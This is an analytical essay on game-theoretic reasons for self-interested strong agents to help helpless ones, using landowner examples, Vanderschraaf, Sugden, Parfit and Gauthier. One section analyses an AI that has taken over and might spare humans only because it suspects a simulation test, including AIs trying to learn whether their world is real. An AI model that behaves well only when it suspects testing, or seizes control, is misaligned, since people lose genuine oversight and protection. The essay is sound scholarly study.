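However much the neighbours care, they can influence the landowner only through something the landowner wants or fears. If the landowner needs neither their trade nor their protection, and they cannot do any damage even by acting together, a boycott will have no effect, however many of them join it. Outside pressure would then have to come from someone stronger than the landowner, and that person might not have arrived yet.

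## Agents who are sometimes helpless themselves

Self-interested neighbours have little reason to defend a smallholder who can do nothing for them. They may have more reason to support a general rule of helping the helpless, because most of them will be helpless at some point. Everyone begins life as an infant, a farmer can break a leg at harvest, and many people need care when they are old. If the neighbours follow the rule at those times, a person who has helped others gets help in return.

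In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) used this idea to answer the Vulnerability Objection, the charge that justice as mutual advantage gives nothing to people who cannot contribute. He argued that the objection assumes a "Contribution Requirement", which reserves the gains from cooperation for those who can and do add to them. To show that the theory doesn't need this requirement, he described a game in which self-interested players share even with people who can give nothing back.

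### The provider-recipient game

The game also appears in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019), and Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022) sets out its rules. The game continues for an indefinite number of periods, and members meet in new pairs each period. Chance makes each active member either a provider or a recipient, while inactive members can only receive.

A provider produces a good and offers the recipient a share. An active recipient can refuse the offer, which destroys the good for both of them (an ultimatum game). An inactive recipient can do nothing (a dictator game), so for that period the provider is the strong party and the recipient the weak one.

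As in Vanderschraaf's rule for agreements, members cooperate only with the innocent. In this game, anyone who has ever offered an innocent recipient less than half is guilty. Providers give half to innocent recipients, whether active or not, and nothing to guilty ones. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and refuse every offer from a guilty one.

Eriksson reports that everyone does better when providers share equally with all recipients than when they are greedy or share only with those who can refuse. To see why, suppose that in ten weeks a member provides five times, for three active recipients (who can refuse) and two inactive ones (who can't), and receives five times, three of them while active. The whole good is worth 1 and half of it is worth 0.7, because the first sacks of grain help a hungry household more than the last.

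| What providers do | From providing | From receiving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share equally with everyone | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Share only with active recipients | 4.1 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Keep everything, if recipients accept this | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If active recipients destroyed the good whenever a provider offered them nothing, greed would bring in only 2.

This result holds only if half the good is worth more than half as much as the whole. If half were worth only 0.5, all three totals would be 5, and members would gain nothing by sharing. At 0.7, a provider who shares gives up 0.3 and the recipient gains 0.7. These are the c and b of a donation game, except that the rule works like insurance, with the return coming from whoever is providing when the giver is helpless.

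A provider could gain 0.3 by keeping everything when the recipient is inactive and cannot retaliate. But the other members can punish the provider. Innocent providers give a guilty member nothing, and active recipients destroy whatever that member produces. The guilty member still profits from providing for inactive recipients, which brings in 2 every ten weeks, compared with 7 for an innocent member. In this example, sharing is at least as good as keeping everything if δ is 0.375 or more.

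As with a boycott, the other members must know of the offence and be willing to punish it. But the only witness may have been unconscious. A hungry recipient may well accept half from a guilty provider anyway, since Eriksson's account of the rule includes no penalty for doing so.

### How often an agent must be helpless

Vanderschraaf also considers a less fortunate member, who meets only inactive recipients when providing. Eriksson reports that this member does better when everyone shares with all recipients than when everyone shares only with active ones, as long as the member is inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

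She does not derive this figure, but it equals 1 − 1/√2, which suggests a possible derivation. Suppose the member is inactive a proportion p of the time and always provides when active. Suppose also that half the good is worth 1/√2, or about 0.707, as it would be if the value of a share were its square root. If everyone shares with all recipients, the member gets 0.707 in every period, whether giving or receiving. If providers share only with active recipients, the member gets 1 when active and nothing when inactive, an average of 1 − p. Sharing with everyone is therefore better for the member when p is above 1 − 0.707, or about 0.293. Vanderschraaf may have reached the same number from other assumptions.

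More generally, an agent who gives up c in each active period and gains b in each helpless one comes out ahead when p is above c/(b + c). This shows which rule the agent would prefer, but the return comes later, so δ matters too. If one refusal means that nobody will ever help the agent again, and helplessness is equally likely in every period, the condition for helping is

δp ≥ c/(b + c).

Suppose the landowner is sometimes too ill to work, and a neighbour's help would then be worth 5 a week. The neighbours help only people who have always helped the helpless, and they count opening the gate as help. Opening it still lowers the landowner's payoff by 1, so the right-hand side is one sixth. With a δ of 0.9, the landowner has a reason to open the gate if they will be ill in at least 18.5% of weeks, which would be unusually often. If the neighbours' help were worth 99, illness in one week in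 ninety would be enough.

Timing matters as well as frequency. Many people expect to be helpless mainly in old age. Suppose the landowner will be strong for forty years, giving up 1 in each, and then helpless for ten, gaining 5 in each. That is a fifth of the time, more than one sixth. But at a yearly δ of 0.95, the young landowner values the ten years of help at 5.2 and the forty years of giving at 17.4. The exchange becomes worthwhile only when old age is about twenty-one years away. If the neighbours would forgive earlier refusals, the landowner could start opening the gate then, but would have no reason to do so when young.

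### People who will never provide

So far, the game explains why members would help people who are helpless now but will provide later. Vanderschraaf meant it to cover more, and in a passage Eriksson quotes, he writes that the inactive members also reflect the fact that some people are vulnerable "all their lives".

Eriksson objects that contributors would do better to share with everyone except the permanently inactive. They would still help most children and anyone who was temporarily ill. They might also agree on insurance for people who become severely disabled later in life. People with severe disabilities from birth would get nothing, so the contributors would divide the same amount among fewer people.

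A simpler game from Sugden helps show how strong this objection is. It models a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection for a colleague who was sick or injured. In each period, one randomly chosen worker is sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. Workers who fail to pay lose their "good standing", and nobody has to contribute for them until they make a payment that the rule requires. Sugden then adds members who fall sick as often as the others and can never pay, but always keep their good standing.

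Suppose there are ten members, and each contribution lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the sick member's by 2. The table shows the average gain per period for each member who can contribute, compared with having no scheme.

| Members who can never pay | Gain if the scheme covers everyone | Gain if it covers only those who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
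| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

When up to four members can never contribute, the others still gain from a scheme that covers everyone, and they can sustain it if they are patient enough. The patience they need, measured by δ, rises from about 0.53 when everyone can contribute to about 0.91 when four cannot. This supports Vanderschraaf's claim that self-interested people can share with those who will never contribute. But the others would always gain more by leaving such members out, as Eriksson says.

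Punishment could make contributors follow the generous version of the rule, which includes people who can never pay. A worker who ignored a collection for such a person would lose good standing, and might then fall sick and get no help. Eriksson asks why self-interested contributors would create or maintain these punishments, when all of them would be better off under a rule that didn't require sharing with the permanently helpless. She doesn't think it is enough to show that punishment could sustain the generous rule, since punishment could sustain almost any rule.

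This objection seems to me stronger against the rule arising than against it lasting. Once everyone follows the rule, a worker who stops helping the permanently helpless will suffer for it, even if all the contributors would prefer a narrower scheme. To change the rule, they would have to agree on a new one and expect each other to follow it.

Sugden doubts that the generous rule could begin as a bargain, because two self-interested people would not agree to help each other if only one of them could help. But he can imagine workers who already help each other moving from the idea that every healthy member should pay to the idea that every healthy member should pay if able. They might also think it inhumane to turn away someone who can't pay. Self-interest could then help maintain a rule that people first adopted out of compassion.

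Contributors can exclude the permanently helpless only if they can identify them. Eriksson thinks they usually can, but she suggests that the difficulty of keeping track may explain why people evolved to share with the vulnerable in general. In the provider-recipient example, suppose one inactive recipient in twenty will never recover. Excluding these recipients would save providers an average of 0.015 for each inactive recipient they met. If checking reduced a provider's payoff by more than this, providers would do better to help every inactive recipient without checking, including those who would never recover. The permanently helpless would lose this protection if the reduction became small enough.

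Another answer is that people who seem unable to contribute do contribute, or could. Eriksson agrees that this is true of many disabled people, and that ramps or rehabilitation would enable more of them to contribute. But self-interested contributors would pay for these only if they got back more than they spent. Other philosophers have suggested that even severely disabled people contribute love, trust or obedience to the law. Eriksson objects that people's survival should not depend on making a provider feel loved, and that contributors have no reason to pay someone to obey the law if that person could do little damage by breaking it. Likewise, the smallholder's promise never to attack the landowner is worth nothing if an attack could do no harm. Eriksson (2024) still held that none of the replies to the Vulnerability Objection succeeds.

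### Whether a possible protection is enough

Vanderschraaf's defenders can reply that he never needed to show that self-interested people would choose the generous rule. In *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Van Schoelandt (2022) distinguishes three claims: that mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably will not protect them. One possible society that protects them is enough to refute the first claim, and Vanderschraaf's game describes such a society.

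This is a good reply to the objection as Vanderschraaf states it, which is that justice as mutual advantage denies the vulnerable any of its benefits. He even concludes that the theory may include too much, because without a Contribution Requirement a society might extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures.

According to the abstract on PhilPapers, Jeppe von Platz's paper *The silver bullet* (2022) accepts that the vulnerable receive concern in some situations in Vanderschraaf's game. But von Platz thinks the objection was always that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations, and no single example can show that this requirement is met. Van Schoelandt concedes that mutual advantage theorists cannot guarantee protection, and says they must argue that a conception of justice need not provide it. To answer the claim that protection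 is improbable, he proposes studying which conditions affect how likely a society is to include the vulnerable.

Whether justice requires a guarantee is a question about duty, and an indifferent landowner can ignore the answer. The landowner's motive depends on whether people nearby follow such a rule and whether the landowner will ever need them to.

### An agent that is never helpless

An agent that is certain never to be helpless has p = 0. The condition δp ≥ c/(b + c) then fails for any δ and any c above 0, because the agent would help others but never need help in return.

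Others might still be able to make an agent follow the rule even if it is never helpless. Suppose one member of the provider-recipient game is never inactive, but otherwise provides and receives like everyone else. This member would get 7.6 every ten weeks if everyone shared only with active recipients, so it would prefer that to sharing with everyone, which gives it 7. But under Vanderschraaf's rule, if it refused to share with the helpless, its total would fall to 2, as it would for any other member. The threshold for δ is 0.375, as before.

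This member has a reason to follow the rule only because others can destroy what it produces and withhold what they produce. An agent that always provides, and never meets a recipient who can refuse, faces neither threat. It gets 1 in each period by keeping everything and 0.7 by sharing, whatever others do.

A very small chance of becoming helpless could give an agent a reason to be kind if kindness required very little. If c is 0.001, b is 5 and δ is 0.9, an agent that expects to be helpless in one period out of 4,500 has just enough reason to help. But someone must be able to help this agent when it is helpless, and must be willing to refuse if it has been unkind. If a neighbour would nurse the landowner whatever happened to the smallholder's crop, the risk of illness gives the landowner no reason to open the gate.

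## An agent unsure whether anyone stronger exists

Illness could make the landowner helpless, and so could a mining company that bought the hills and dammed the stream above the landowner's gate. If the company would treat the landowner as the landowner had treated the smallholder, the landowner would have a reason to open the gate now, even though the smallholder can do nothing and the company may never come.

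This argument could apply to agents that the argument from the risk of illness does not cover. A very powerful agent might be sure it will never fall ill, but would find it harder to be sure that nobody stronger exists.

### A chain of civilizations

Imagine a series of civilizations, each stronger than the one before. When a civilization discovers a weaker one, it can be kind, which gives each side a payoff of 2, or selfish, which gives the stronger side 3 and the weaker side 0. The weaker side cannot retaliate. The table shows each civilization's total payoff from dealing with its neighbours in the series.

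| | If all are kind | If all are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakest** | 2 | 0 |
| **Any in between** | 4 | 3 |
| **Strongest** | 2 | 3 |

Every civilization except the strongest does better when all are kind. But a civilization that has just discovered a weaker one gains 1 by being selfish, unless its selfishness affects how a stronger civilization will treat it.

Suppose a stronger civilization will arrive with probability p, and will treat this civilization the way this civilization treated the weaker one. Kindness is then worth 2 now and another 2 with probability p, for an expected total of 2 + 2p. Selfishness is worth 3, so kindness is at least as good if p is at least one half.

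In general, kindness is worthwhile if p, the chance that a stronger agent will come, is at least c/b, where c is what the agent gives up by being kind and b is what it would gain from the stronger agent's kindness. (An agent that discounts the future by a factor δ must use δp instead of p.) The landowner gives up 1 by opening the gate. If the company's restraint would be worth 5 to the landowner, a one in five chance that the company will come is enough.

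Universal selfishness is also an equilibrium. If stronger civilizations exploit everyone they find, a kind civilization gives up 1 and gets nothing back. Whether to be kind depends on the chance of meeting a stronger civilization that treats the kind better than the selfish. If a stronger civilization will arrive with probability 0.9, and six in ten stronger civilizations follow the rule, that chance is 0.54 and kindness is the better choice. If only five in ten follow it, the chance falls to 0.45, which is too low to justify kindness. Stronger civilizations that are kind to everyone don't affect the choice, because they would be just as kind to a selfish civilization.

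The civilizations may not settle on kindness even though nearly all of them prefer it. They act one at a time, perhaps millions of years apart, and have no chance to agree on a rule. The first to be kind would be gambling that later ones will think the same way.

### Punishing the selfish

Copying what the weaker civilization did is not a good enough rule. Suppose B has been selfish, and a stronger civilization, C, discovers B. If C copies B's selfishness, it gets 3 now, but the next civilization will copy C and leave it with nothing. If C spares B, it gets 2 + 2p. When p is above one half, C does better by sparing B, so B had no reason to fear punishment.

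The remedy is to count a civilization as guilty only if it was selfish toward an innocent one, as in Vanderschraaf's rule for broken agreements. C can then exploit B and stay innocent, which is worth 3 + 2p to C. Punishing B leaves C better off by 1, so the threat is credible. Many other punishments would hurt whoever carried them out, as when the neighbours give up a good customer.

Punishment that profits the punisher is also open to abuse. If C can persuade later civilizations that B was guilty, C may exploit B without penalty. So if C wants what B has, it has a reason to search B's past for cruelty, or to invent some.

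### Where the chain ends

A civilization that knows it is the strongest there will ever be has no one to fear and will be selfish. The next strongest then has nothing to gain from being kind to it. If everyone knows which civilization is the strongest, the same reasoning removes each weaker civilization's reason to cooperate, just as cooperation breaks down in a repeated game when the players know which round is the last.

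Reciprocity can fail even when the weaker civilizations are unsure whether anyone stronger exists. Suppose the weakest civilization that has a choice thinks there is a 90% chance that someone stronger will arrive. The next weakest puts the chance at 80%, the one after that at 70%, and so on, and they all know each other's estimates. The civilization that puts it at 40% will be selfish, because kindness is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 50%. The civilization before it puts the chance at exactly 50%, but it knows that whoever comes will be selfish regardless, so it has no reason to be kind either. The same reasoning applies to every weaker civilization, including the one that was 90% sure.

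An agent therefore needs to believe both that someone stronger may come and that the stronger agent will have its own reason to follow the rule, which requires that agent to be unsure whether it is the strongest. Every civilization could have such a reason if none knew its place in the series, or if kindness lowered their payoffs less as they grew stronger. For example, a civilization that sees a 40% chance that someone stronger exists will still be kind if kindness lowers its payoff by 0.6 instead of 1, because the chance it needs is then only 0.6/2, or 30%. But an agent certain that nobody stronger exists will not be persuaded as long as kindness lowers its payoff at all.

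It is hard to say how likely an agent is to become certain that no one stronger exists. Growing stronger and exploring further would usually lower its estimate of the probability that someone stronger does. If so, reciprocity gives the least reason for restraint to the agents whose restraint matters most to others.

### What the stronger agent must know

The stronger agent can respond to past conduct only if it can find out about it. Suppose it mistakes a kind civilization for a selfish one with probability e, and makes the opposite mistake just as often. Being kind then raises the chance of good treatment by only 1 − 2e, and the condition becomes

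p ≥ 1/(2(1 − 2e)).

If the stronger agent is wrong one time in ten, kindness is worthwhile only if p, the probability that a stronger agent will arrive, is at least 0.625. If it is wrong one time in four, kindness is worthwhile only if a stronger agent is certain to arrive.

The innocence rule requires even more information. To judge whether C was right to exploit B, the next civilization must know how B treated A and whether A was innocent. C may hold most of the evidence and could have destroyed the rest. The best evidence that a strong party was kind may be that the weak party has survived and can be asked how it was treated.

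The stronger agent must also decide who counts as a weaker agent. People have the same kind of power over most animals as the stronger civilization has over the weaker one. If animals count, a landowner who opens the gate to the smallholder but keeps hens in misery could fail the test. Suppose the company's restraint is worth 5 to the landowner and the company will come with probability one half, so the expected value of that restraint is 2.5. The landowner gives up 1 by helping the smallholder and would give up 1 more by treating the hens well. Treating the hens well is worthwhile if the landowner thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the company cares about hens.

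This is a reason for a cautious agent to be kind to more creatures than it thinks matter. But under the innocence rule, counting more creatures also makes more agents guilty. If hens count, the smallholder may have mistreated some too, and the landowner could then keep the gate shut without losing anything.

### Generations instead of civilizations

Economists have studied a more familiar chain, in which people are strong when young and weak when old. Suppose each working generation can give up 1 to provide 2 to the retired generation. The retired can offer nothing in return, but the next generation can refuse to support anyone who did not support their elders. Hammond's *Charity* (1975) began a literature on how rewards and penalties passed from one generation to the next can sustain cooperation.

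Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem for a permanent organization whose members have finite lives. The members can nearly achieve any outcome that benefits all of them, if their lives and the overlaps between them are long enough. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, similarly argued that belonging to such an organization makes people cooperate more. He showed that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks, because they have the most time left to benefit from others' cooperation in return, while someone about to retire has almost none.

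These results depend on conditions that a chain of civilizations may lack. Nearly everyone expects to grow old, so p is high, and it does not fall from one generation to the next. Colleagues also work together for years, whereas two civilizations might meet only once, and one of them might not survive the meeting.

Lagunoff and Matsui (2001), in *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, studied the role of memory and communication in organizations where each person replaces a predecessor and has not witnessed earlier events. A stronger civilization would usually be in the same position as these newcomers, and might have only the previous strong party's account of earlier events.

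### A tournament in which players can die

An informal computer experiment tested whether kindness toward weaker players can survive when the strong can kill. In its version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player's points were also its power, which affected the payoffs when it met a weaker or stronger player. A player whose points fell to zero died. Any player that defected first against a non-aggressor was labeled an aggressor, and other players could see the label.

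The "Opportunist" strategy defected against weaker players and played tit for tat against the rest. "Avenger" retaliated permanently, and also attacked anyone who had attacked others. With Avengers present, the strategies that never attacked first won if the game went on long enough. Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlived everyone else. A milder strategy, which opened by defecting against aggressors but otherwise played tit for tat, was not enough to prevent this.

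In the default version, 60 of the 150 players were cooperative in this sense. About 15 of them, or one in four, survived to round 200, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the others. When 50 Avengers faced 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers survived on average and no Opportunists did.

A later version replaced the public label with alliances, so that attacking a player made enemies of its allies. The cooperative players still usually won, even when others blamed the victim for half of all first attacks. This is more encouraging than Vanderschraaf's simulation of false blacklists, where the cheats did better. The cooperative players probably won because aggressive players kept attacking their own allies, and the others eventually blamed the attacker.

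The tournament shows that Opportunists can do badly in a crowd of near equals, some of whom will avenge a stranger. The programmer gave the Avengers that willingness, so the result does not explain why a self-interested player would have it. Nor does it show that the weak would be safe from an agent already stronger than all the others together. An Opportunist that outlives everyone is in that position, and nothing in the game can then punish it for what it did.

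Unequal power looks more harmful to cooperation when players respond only to what others have done to them. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* combined evolutionary theory with simulations of the prisoner's dilemma and a related game, and found that differences in power made cooperation less likely to evolve. Cooperation in the tournament may therefore depend mostly on third parties who take up other players' grievances.

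### An agent that might be in a test

A stronger agent might already exist, having made the world in which the strong party lives. A powerful AI could wonder whether it is in a computer simulation that someone built to see how it treats people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a version of this idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, the AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward.

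If the world might be a simulation, even its strongest agent has some reason to doubt that it is the strongest agent there is. A simulator could observe everything, so it would not lack evidence of how that agent behaved.

The most detailed proposal is Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Matolcsi suggests that if humanity keeps control of AI and spreads across the universe, it should simulate many societies that are about to build a powerful AI. When an AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators give it ten real planets to use as it likes if it leaves the people free and safe on their own planet. If it doesn't, it can expect at best a computer to run on.

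An AI that takes over in the real world would not know whether it was in one of these tests. Let s be the chance that it is, R the reward for passing, and c what it gives up by sparing people if the world is real. Assuming that nothing inside a test has value for the AI, sparing people pays if

sR ≥ (1 − s)c.

In Matolcsi's example, an AI that spares people gives up one planet and might gain ten. It should spare them if it thinks the chance that it is in a test is at least one in eleven.

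The AI might later discover that its world is real, and would then have no reason to keep sparing people. Matolcsi therefore requires it to modify itself so that it can never harm people, before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real. An AI that tries to find out before modifying itself also fails his tests. An AI that cannot bind itself this way could pass a test that ended early, but it would not give real people lasting protection.

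### Who pays for the test

Simulators can raise s, the probability that an AI is in a test, by running more tests, but this does not reduce the total reward they must give. Suppose that out of every hundred civilizations, one keeps control of its AI and 99 lose control to AIs that would each give up one planet to spare their makers. If the successful civilization runs 1,000 tests, 1,000 AIs are in tests and 99 are not, so s is about 91%. The smallest sufficient reward is then 0.099 planets per test, or 99 planets in total.

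With ten times as many tests, a tenth of the reward for each would be enough, and the total would still be 99. An AI that wants as many planets as possible on average needs the successful civilizations to give out at least as much as the other civilizations' AIs give up. Matolcsi accepts that there is no trick in the proposal, and describes it as people in luckier worlds giving up planets so that people in unluckier ones survive. The AI's reason to spare the weak therefore comes from others who care about them and have become strong.

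Matolcsi discusses Nate Soares's objection that successful civilizations may be too rare to offer much to the ones that fail. Soares thinks that if success were as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, the winners could hardly secure a single star for the losers even if they gave up everything they had. Matolcsi answers that the relevant chance is that of success for civilizations roughly like ours, not for ours from its present position, and he doubts that it is so small.

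The AI may also give up much more than a planet if sparing people slows its expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that three galaxies move permanently out of reach with each year of delay. A reward of ten planets would not make up for that unless the AI was almost certain that it was in a test. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay loses no more than one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe, and thinks enough people would be willing to give up that much.

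One reply to Matolcsi is that an AI that won could also run simulations, placing many young AIs in worlds where sparing people brings no reward. Any young AI would then be less confident that kindness is rewarded. If AIs usually win, they would have more resources for this than humans would. By the same argument, the losing side could expect only a share in proportion to the chance it had of winning. This is close to what the calculation above suggests, since a larger chance of success means more civilizations able to offer a reward.

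### Testers who want opposite things

An AI that suspects it is being tested must still guess what the tester wants. Pascal's wager is the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists. Its critics raise a similar difficulty when they point out that another god might punish the same belief.

Suppose the reward is ten planets and the sacrifice is one, as before, and the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a test that rewards kindness. Sparing people has an expected gain of 1 planet and an expected loss of 0.9, so the AI should spare them. If there is also a 2% chance of a tester that pays the same reward for ruthlessness, the expected gain falls to 0.8 and the expected loss to 0.88, so the AI should not spare them. A small chance of an opposite tester can reverse the decision when the expected gain from kindness is only slightly larger than the expected loss.

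Many possible simulators would reward neither kindness nor cruelty. *Our Reality* describes a scenario in which our world is a simulation run by a machine that wants to make paperclips and needs an accurate model of the unsimulated universe. Such a simulator might prefer an AI to do whatever it would have done anyway. The possibility of simulators like this makes it less likely that the AI is in a test of kindness, but does not give it a reason to be cruel.

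Matolcsi admits that the AI might become so unsure about its simulators that it ignores them. He thinks this is unlikely, because a successful human civilization would have at least as good a reason to simulate Earth as an unfriendly AI would. His argument may be right about Earth, but it depends on which simulators exist and what they want, and there is almost no evidence about either. The argument also does not help a weak party whose descendants could never have become simulators.

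Someone might try to give an AI the belief directly. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes "Simulation Theology", a worldview designed for AI systems, and describes ways to test whether it makes them less deceptive. Even if it does, a more capable AI could re-examine the belief and give it up.

### The older superintelligence

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* describes a bargain that begins without any test, message or meeting. More than two billion years ago, a machine called 9-tsiak wakes near the centre of a galaxy, wanting only to maximise a variable called A. It reasons that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, and that any older one would have an unbeatable lead.

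The younger machine builds a model of the older one in its own mind and negotiates with the model instead of trying to contact the real machine. The model explains that the oldest superintelligence was also afraid when it awoke, because it couldn't know it was the oldest. Each machine therefore has a reason to accept the same terms, under which the stronger protects the weaker's values as long as this is not too inconvenient.

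The story tries to avoid the problem at the top of the chain by having the strongest machine accept the terms before it knows that it is the strongest. But the machine must also keep to them afterward, when it has nothing more to gain.

How much the machines gain from the bargain depends on what they want. As in the provider-recipient game, sharing helps them only if they value half the universe more than half as much as all of it. One of the story's readers pointed out that a machine that valued every part of the universe equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of getting all of it to getting half for certain.

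So far, only superintelligences benefit. The model then asks 9-tsiak to spare the living species that might one day create one, and warns that if it exists, it will destroy any machine that has not committed itself to sparing them. 9-tsiak agrees to leave undisturbed every planet with intelligent life or the potential for it, and humanity later benefits.

The threat of punishment is the weakest part of the bargain, because any machine able to carry it out already exists and its makers no longer need protecting. Another reader objected that the machine might have to fight a rival that had grown richer by conquest. Punishing the guilty benefits the punisher in the chain of civilizations, but here it could destroy the punisher and would benefit only machines that do not exist yet.

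The machines can reach these terms without communicating, but each must model the other accurately enough to know what it would agree to. One can punish the other only if they make contact, and the negotiation in the story ends with the expectation that they will meet.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests more generally that there is probably a "cosmic host", a being or set of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of existence. The host could consist of advanced civilizations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. His reasons for thinking it exists include that the universe may be infinite and that we may be in a simulation.

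The host might care about places it cannot reach. Bostrom describes how it could still influence them by predicting what agents there will do and adjusting its own conduct in places those agents care about. This would require no contact in either direction. The agents might also come within the host's reach later, for instance when a more advanced civilization finds them, and the host could then use ordinary rewards and punishments.

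Bostrom argues that if the host has norms, weaker civilizations have prudential and moral reasons to respect them. In one of his moral examples, a traveller in a sleeping compartment is strong enough to shut the window but leaves it open because the others prefer it that way. A self-interested agent would need the prudential reasons, and to act on them it would have to guess the norms correctly.

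The cosmic host's norms might not favour the weak. Bostrom presumes that a good "cosmic citizen" is cooperative and respects the host's interests, but the host is by definition powerful. He mentions several ways its members' preferences might count, including one that gives more powerful civilizations more votes. An agent that feared such a host would have a reason to obey it, but would be kind to weaker agents only if the host cared about them.

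Bostrom also notes that some prudential reasons might depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilization would lack. He compares this to choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", where people do not know their own position, and so the prudent choice and the moral choice may be much the same. A landowner who does not know whether the company exists has this kind of uncertainty, but may resolve it by buying a map of the hills.

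## Commitment and shared reasoning in place of punishment

Suppose the landowner buys the map and finds nobody upstream. From now on, nothing the landowner does to the smallholder will bring a reward or a penalty. But perhaps the smallholder once owned both banks of the stream, and let the landowner build the gate in return for a promise to open it in every dry week. The smallholder could have refused then, but can do nothing now that the gate is built.

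The second premise of the argument against kindness is that an indifferent agent has a reason to help only if it can expect to end up better off by helping than by refusing. A landowner who keeps the promise ends up worse off than by breaking it, but a landowner who was plainly going to break it would never have got the gate. People who keep such promises can therefore do better than people who don't, even though keeping the promise is never the better choice when the time comes. If this gives the landowner a reason to open the gate, the second premise is false.

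### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver is a stranger who could take him home. Parfit offers a large reward, but cannot pay it until he gets there. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he was home, so he knows he would not pay. The stranger can see this too, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

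He cannot escape by deciding to pay, because he cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do. He would have been better off if he were trustworthy and kept his promises even at a loss.

Real strangers are harder to read. Suppose the party that must act first accepts a trustworthy person's promise with probability t and an untrustworthy person's with probability u. Let b be the value of what the promise obtains, and c what the person gives up by keeping it. A trustworthy person can expect t(b − c), and an untrustworthy one ub. Trustworthiness is at least as good if

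1 − u/t ≥ c/b.

If the gate is worth 10 to the landowner over the years, and keeping the promise takes away 4 of that, the right-hand side is 0.4. If smallholders believe 90% of trustworthy landowners, they must believe no more than 54% of untrustworthy ones for the trustworthy to do at least as well. The ratio c/b, which in repeated play determined how much weight the strong party had to put on the future, here determines how well the weak party must judge character. If smallholders cannot tell the two kinds of landowner apart, u equals t, the left-hand side is zero, and untrustworthy landowners do better, however little the promise requires.

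### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier tried to base a theory of morality on this kind of advantage in *Morals by Agreement*. He contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best by its own preferences, taking other people's conduct as given. A constrained maximiser does its part in a fair joint plan if it expects the others to do theirs and the plan leaves it better off than everyone acting alone would. Otherwise it behaves like a straightforward maximiser. It will therefore cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, but only with a partner it recognises as another constrained maximiser.

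As Mintoff summarises the argument, such cooperation is rational when others are sufficiently cooperative and know enough about how each person is disposed to behave. A short calculation gives the required levels. Let exploiting a cooperator be worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, and being exploited 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to detect a straightforward maximiser and is exploited.

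Everyone can count on 1/3 from mutual defection. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 when it meets one of its own kind and they recognise each other, and loses 1/3 when someone exploits it. Its expected payoff is

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever it meets a constrained maximiser and escapes detection, so it can expect

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained maximiser does better if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Collecting the terms in q gives rp > (r + 1)q, or

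p/q > (r + 1)/r.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed | If p is 0.8, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 0.34 |
| Nearly 100% | 2 | 0.40 |

Even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, successful recognition must be twice as likely as exploitation. When constrained maximisers are rare, they must be very good at spotting defectors, because they seldom meet anyone worth cooperating with.

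Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the condition by allowing for accidental exploitation, as might happen when one cooperator recognises another but is not recognised in return. He also objects that Gauthier's argument works only for a single person joining a population that follows simple rules instead of choosing rationally. That person can treat r as fixed, but if everyone is choosing, r depends on what they all choose. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, for example, the disposition is worth having only if more than a third of the others have it, so a population of straightforward maximisers would stay as it was.

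### A partner with no choice to make

In *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden argues that it is coherent to say a rational player could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Critics have sometimes denied this on the grounds that the payoffs already include everything the player wants. Sugden takes payoffs to measure what people prefer when they choose alone, which leaves open how they should choose when the result also depends on another rational person.

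Sugden sees constrained maximisation as a form of "team reasoning". He imagines two footballers who must choose the same side of the pitch without speaking. The chance of a goal is 10% if both go left, 11% if both go right, and zero if they choose different sides. It seems obvious that they should go right, but a player who asks only "What should I do, given what I expect my teammate to do?" never gets a decisive reason to, because the teammate is asking the same thing. Asking "What should we do?" solves the problem, since going right gives the pair their best chance of scoring.

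If the landowner and the smallholder were a team that wanted the largest total payoff, they would open the gate, since the smallholder gains 5 and the landowner loses only 1. But a landowner who wanted the largest total would already care about the smallholder. Gauthier's constrained maximiser joins a plan only if it expects to gain from it, so in the landowner's place it would not open the gate, which would leave it with −1 instead of 0.

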